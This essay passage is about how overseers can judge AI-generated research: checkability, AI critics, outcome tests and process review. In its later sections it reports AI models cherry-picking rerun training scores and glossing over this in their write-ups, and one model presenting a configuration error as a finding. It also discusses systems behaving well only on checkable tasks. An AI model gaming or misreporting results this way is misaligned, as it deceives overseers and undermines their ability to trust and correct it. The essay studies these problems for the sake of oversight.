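Even if AI systems develop new concepts, overseers may not need those concepts to judge the results. Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. In "number go up" research, people try to improve a precise score, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In what he calls normal science, they have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

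Carlsmith's "normal science" is broader than Kuhn's. Kuhn saw relativity as a revolution, the opposite of normal science. Carlsmith counts it as checkable because physicists could test its predictions even if they found its concepts strange.

That is a strong reply to the worry about overseers. A judge can have outdated ideas about space and time and still see that a prediction came true. But relativity is a less tidy example than it looks. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light out and back along two perpendicular paths. Physicists believed that light travelled at a speed *c* through an invisible medium called the ether. If the earth moves through the ether at a speed *v* in the direction of one path, and both paths have length *L*, the round trips should take

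along the motion: (2*L*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²)

across the motion: (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The first of the two times is slightly longer, but Michelson and Morley could not detect a difference. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Shortening *L* by that factor in the first formula makes the two times equal. In 1905 Einstein dropped the ether and assumed that light has the same speed for every observer in steady motion, which also makes the times equal.

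Djajadikerta says that Einstein's and Lorentz's theories at first explained the known data about equally well, and that Einstein's won because it proved more fruitful, leading for example to *E* = *mc*². An overseer in 1905 who scored theories on accuracy alone would have had no reason to reject Einstein's, but also no reason to prefer it. To prefer it, the overseer would have had to care more about simplicity than about the ether, which Lord Kelvin had called the only thing in physics we could be absolutely certain existed.

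Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which includes some alignment research, such as plans for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can first automate the alignment research that experiments can test, and then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. His essay is mainly about AI that matches the best human researchers, which he acknowledges is an easier case than superhuman science.

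Some of Carlsmith's critics replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. One of their examples is the time nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, which some sources put at about one millisecond and others at about ten. The shorter figure is probably the time the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells, which someone assumed was due to reabsorption when much of the chemical drifts away. Repeating both measurements would only produce the same two numbers, so resolving the discrepancy requires someone to notice the assumption.

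This is still normal science by Carlsmith's definition, because an experiment can probably test the explanation once someone suggests it. That seems right, but an overseer who has no hint that a paper contains a hidden assumption may never order the experiment.

Another critic thought the three categories were a distraction and that what matters is how easy work is to check. According to this critic, a few scientists can judge a new idea from hints, while the rest need overwhelming evidence. Supporters of plate tectonics could keep collecting evidence until the doubters gave in. Philosophers usually can't gather such evidence, so bad ideas survive in philosophy.

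The history of continental drift fits this account fairly well, but it also shows how slow the method can be. It is also easier to tell in hindsight who judged the hints well, since supporters of an expanding earth also thought they were reading them correctly.

### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

Many plans for overseeing AI assume that checking work is easier than producing it, which isn't always true. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

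But an overseer can send back any program whose author hasn't made it obvious that it stops. Similarly, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is much harder. Someone asked to confirm that 8,051 is the product of two primes would have to search for them. If the author supplies 83 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them and quickly confirm that both are prime.

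Overseers can demand work that comes with a check they can follow, as Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. But they will then reject sound work whose author can't supply one. A new theory may have no such check until people have worked with it for years.

Overseers could also ask other AI systems to look for flaws, and would then only have to confirm what those systems found. A flaw can be very hard to find but easy to confirm, as with a security hole in a program. Confirming that a paper has no serious flaw is harder, even when the AI critics find nothing, because every step has to be checked and one undetected mistake can be enough to ruin the work.

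Suppose an overseer has 100 papers, of which 20 are sound, and an AI critic exposes a real flaw in 80% of the unsound ones. That leaves 36 papers, of which only 20 are sound. If the critic caught 99% of the unsound papers, about 96% of those left would be sound. The overseer therefore needs to know how good the critic is. They can plant mistakes in papers and see how many the critic finds, but they can only plant kinds of mistake that people already know how to make. If a new framework allows new kinds of mistake, this test doesn't measure how well the critic finds them.

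Confirming a flaw is also a less reliable way to judge work when the standards are in dispute. Newton's critics were right that his theory gave no mechanism for gravity, and AI critics that have learned our standards could find many true objections of this kind.

### Tests by outcome

An outcome can sometimes settle a disagreement between an AI system and its judges without either side explaining anything. Manheim asks what would happen if a system could detect cancer on a scan where no doctor could. Suppose it flags ten scans that doctors consider clear, and eight of those patients have a detectable cancer a year later. The system made ten mistakes if it is scored against the doctors' original labels, but only two if it is scored against what happened to the patients.

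Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check. Following up the patients isn't especially difficult, but somebody has to plan and pay for it before knowing that the doctors were wrong. Treatment recommendations are harder to check, because a treatment that doctors refuse to give has no outcome. Doctors would have to test some of the recommendations they disagreed with, in a trial with proper safeguards.

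Carter thinks that discoveries nobody can interpret can't be used. His own example suggests that people can use discoveries without understanding them well. Millions have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, and scientists still don't fully know how it works. Carter replies that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, which may not be true of discoveries by AI. But a clinical trial can test a drug whatever theory it came from, so an overseer could reward a system for a drug that works while still unsure about the theory.

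Outcome tests help least when a developer has to decide before the outcome is known. For example, a developer wants to know that a plan for controlling a very capable AI system is sound before relying on it. An outcome may also depend on the disputed concepts, as it did with childbed fever.

### Learning the concepts with AI's help

If outcomes are slow or unavailable, overseers may have to learn the new concepts, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's. Carter wants systems that explain findings rather than make them, to serve as a "translation layer" between human and AI science. Kuhn would probably have said that overseers need to be taught the new concepts more than they need translations of them.

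Current models have some trouble with explanation even as an ordinary writing task. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that leading models overuse features known to slow readers down, including rare word combinations and nouns turned into verbs. The effect was smaller in essays than in conversations, and this problem seems much easier to fix than a missing concept.

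How people study with AI may matter more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help. When they lost it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The researchers suspect that those who had used AI had come to expect immediate answers.

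These were short experiments on simple tasks, so they don't rule out AI teaching people a new science. But an overseer who lets an AI system work through every example may feel they understand a concept they can't use. They should try some cases alone before grading anything.

AI could also help judge the work. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of articles with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, without knowing which were which.

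Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Still, AI reviewers are probably now good enough to considerably reduce the problem of volume. It is much less clear that they help with outdated standards. Former editors know what a good review looks like in their field, so an AI system may please them by applying the field's current standards very well.

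### Judging the process

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work may be able to judge the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate. A reader can judge the output by examining the book, or judge the process by looking into the professors who wrote it and how they worked. Most real evaluation involves some of both.

Carlsmith also uses string theory to show why judging the output may not be enough. A huge team of ordinary online workers assessing a new string theory paper would probably do badly, even if someone split the task into small questions and let them listen to AI systems debating the answers. Carlsmith suggests that string theorists might be in the same position if AI systems produced superhuman string theory.

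Overseers can judge the process behind AI research by studying how a system behaves on tasks where they can check its output, and then asking whether it will behave the same way elsewhere. They can also use tools to inspect the system's internal workings. If a system has made no dishonest report in 300 randomly chosen tasks, we can be about 95% confident that its rate of dishonesty on such tasks is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. It is harder to decide whether research in a new framework is the same sort of task. A system that could detect which tasks people can check might also behave well only on those.

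Examining the research process has already exposed problems that a finished paper would not show. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After Epoch adjusted for its slowness, Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, and Fable 5's achieved none.

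Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If luck typically moves a score by one point either way, the best of ten runs of a method that does nothing will on average come out about one and a half points ahead. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a judge who read only the write-ups could easily have missed the problem.

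*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that an automated reviewer of AI-written papers can't be trusted on its own. Reviewing the papers together with the materials behind them revealed three kinds of failure.

A good process doesn't guarantee a true theory. Priestley was a careful and honest experimenter, yet he defended phlogiston until he died. Judging the process mainly helps overseers catch carelessness and deceit, and decide whose strange results deserve more study.

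In a footnote, Carlsmith asks whether Einstein, or a whole team of Einsteins, could have deliberately convinced physicists of false theories if the physicists were watching for deception. He expects people to disagree, but thinks that experiments and formal checks would limit such sabotage much more than argument alone would. Either way, Einstein could have kept his best ideas to himself, and other physicists could hardly have known.

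### Incommensurability as an excuse

If overseers believe that their standards may be out of date, an AI system or its developer can answer any criticism by saying that the overseers lack the concepts to understand the work. This is a good excuse because it is sometimes true. Mochizuki has said something like this about his critics for years.

At present, when an AI's scientific claim looks wrong to overseers, the reason is usually an ordinary mistake by the AI. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other language models but set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An open-minded judge might have taken this for a surprising discovery, but a look at the settings would have revealed the mistake without any new concepts.

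Overseers who give credit for work they can't follow also encourage obscurity. Writing something obscure is much easier than developing a better framework, so a system in training would probably learn to do that first. The write-ups in Epoch's training experiment already showed some of this tendency. They described the models' new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them.

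Overseers can reasonably ask the author to say exactly which old standard fails and why. Supporters of quasicrystals could do this, because they rejected only the belief that sharp diffraction spots require a repeating pattern. Supporters of cold fusion had an excuse they could reuse after every failed experiment. Another good sign is that the author names a result, in terms both sides understand, that would make them withdraw the claim.

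Some good theories will fail this test at first because their authors don't yet know what the theories predict. An overseer could mark such work "can't tell" and leave it out of training, which avoids punishing a good idea or rewarding an obscure one. But a system rewarded only for familiar work will still learn to produce familiar work. To avoid that, the overseer has to return to some of the undecided cases and fund the experiments or months of study needed to settle them.
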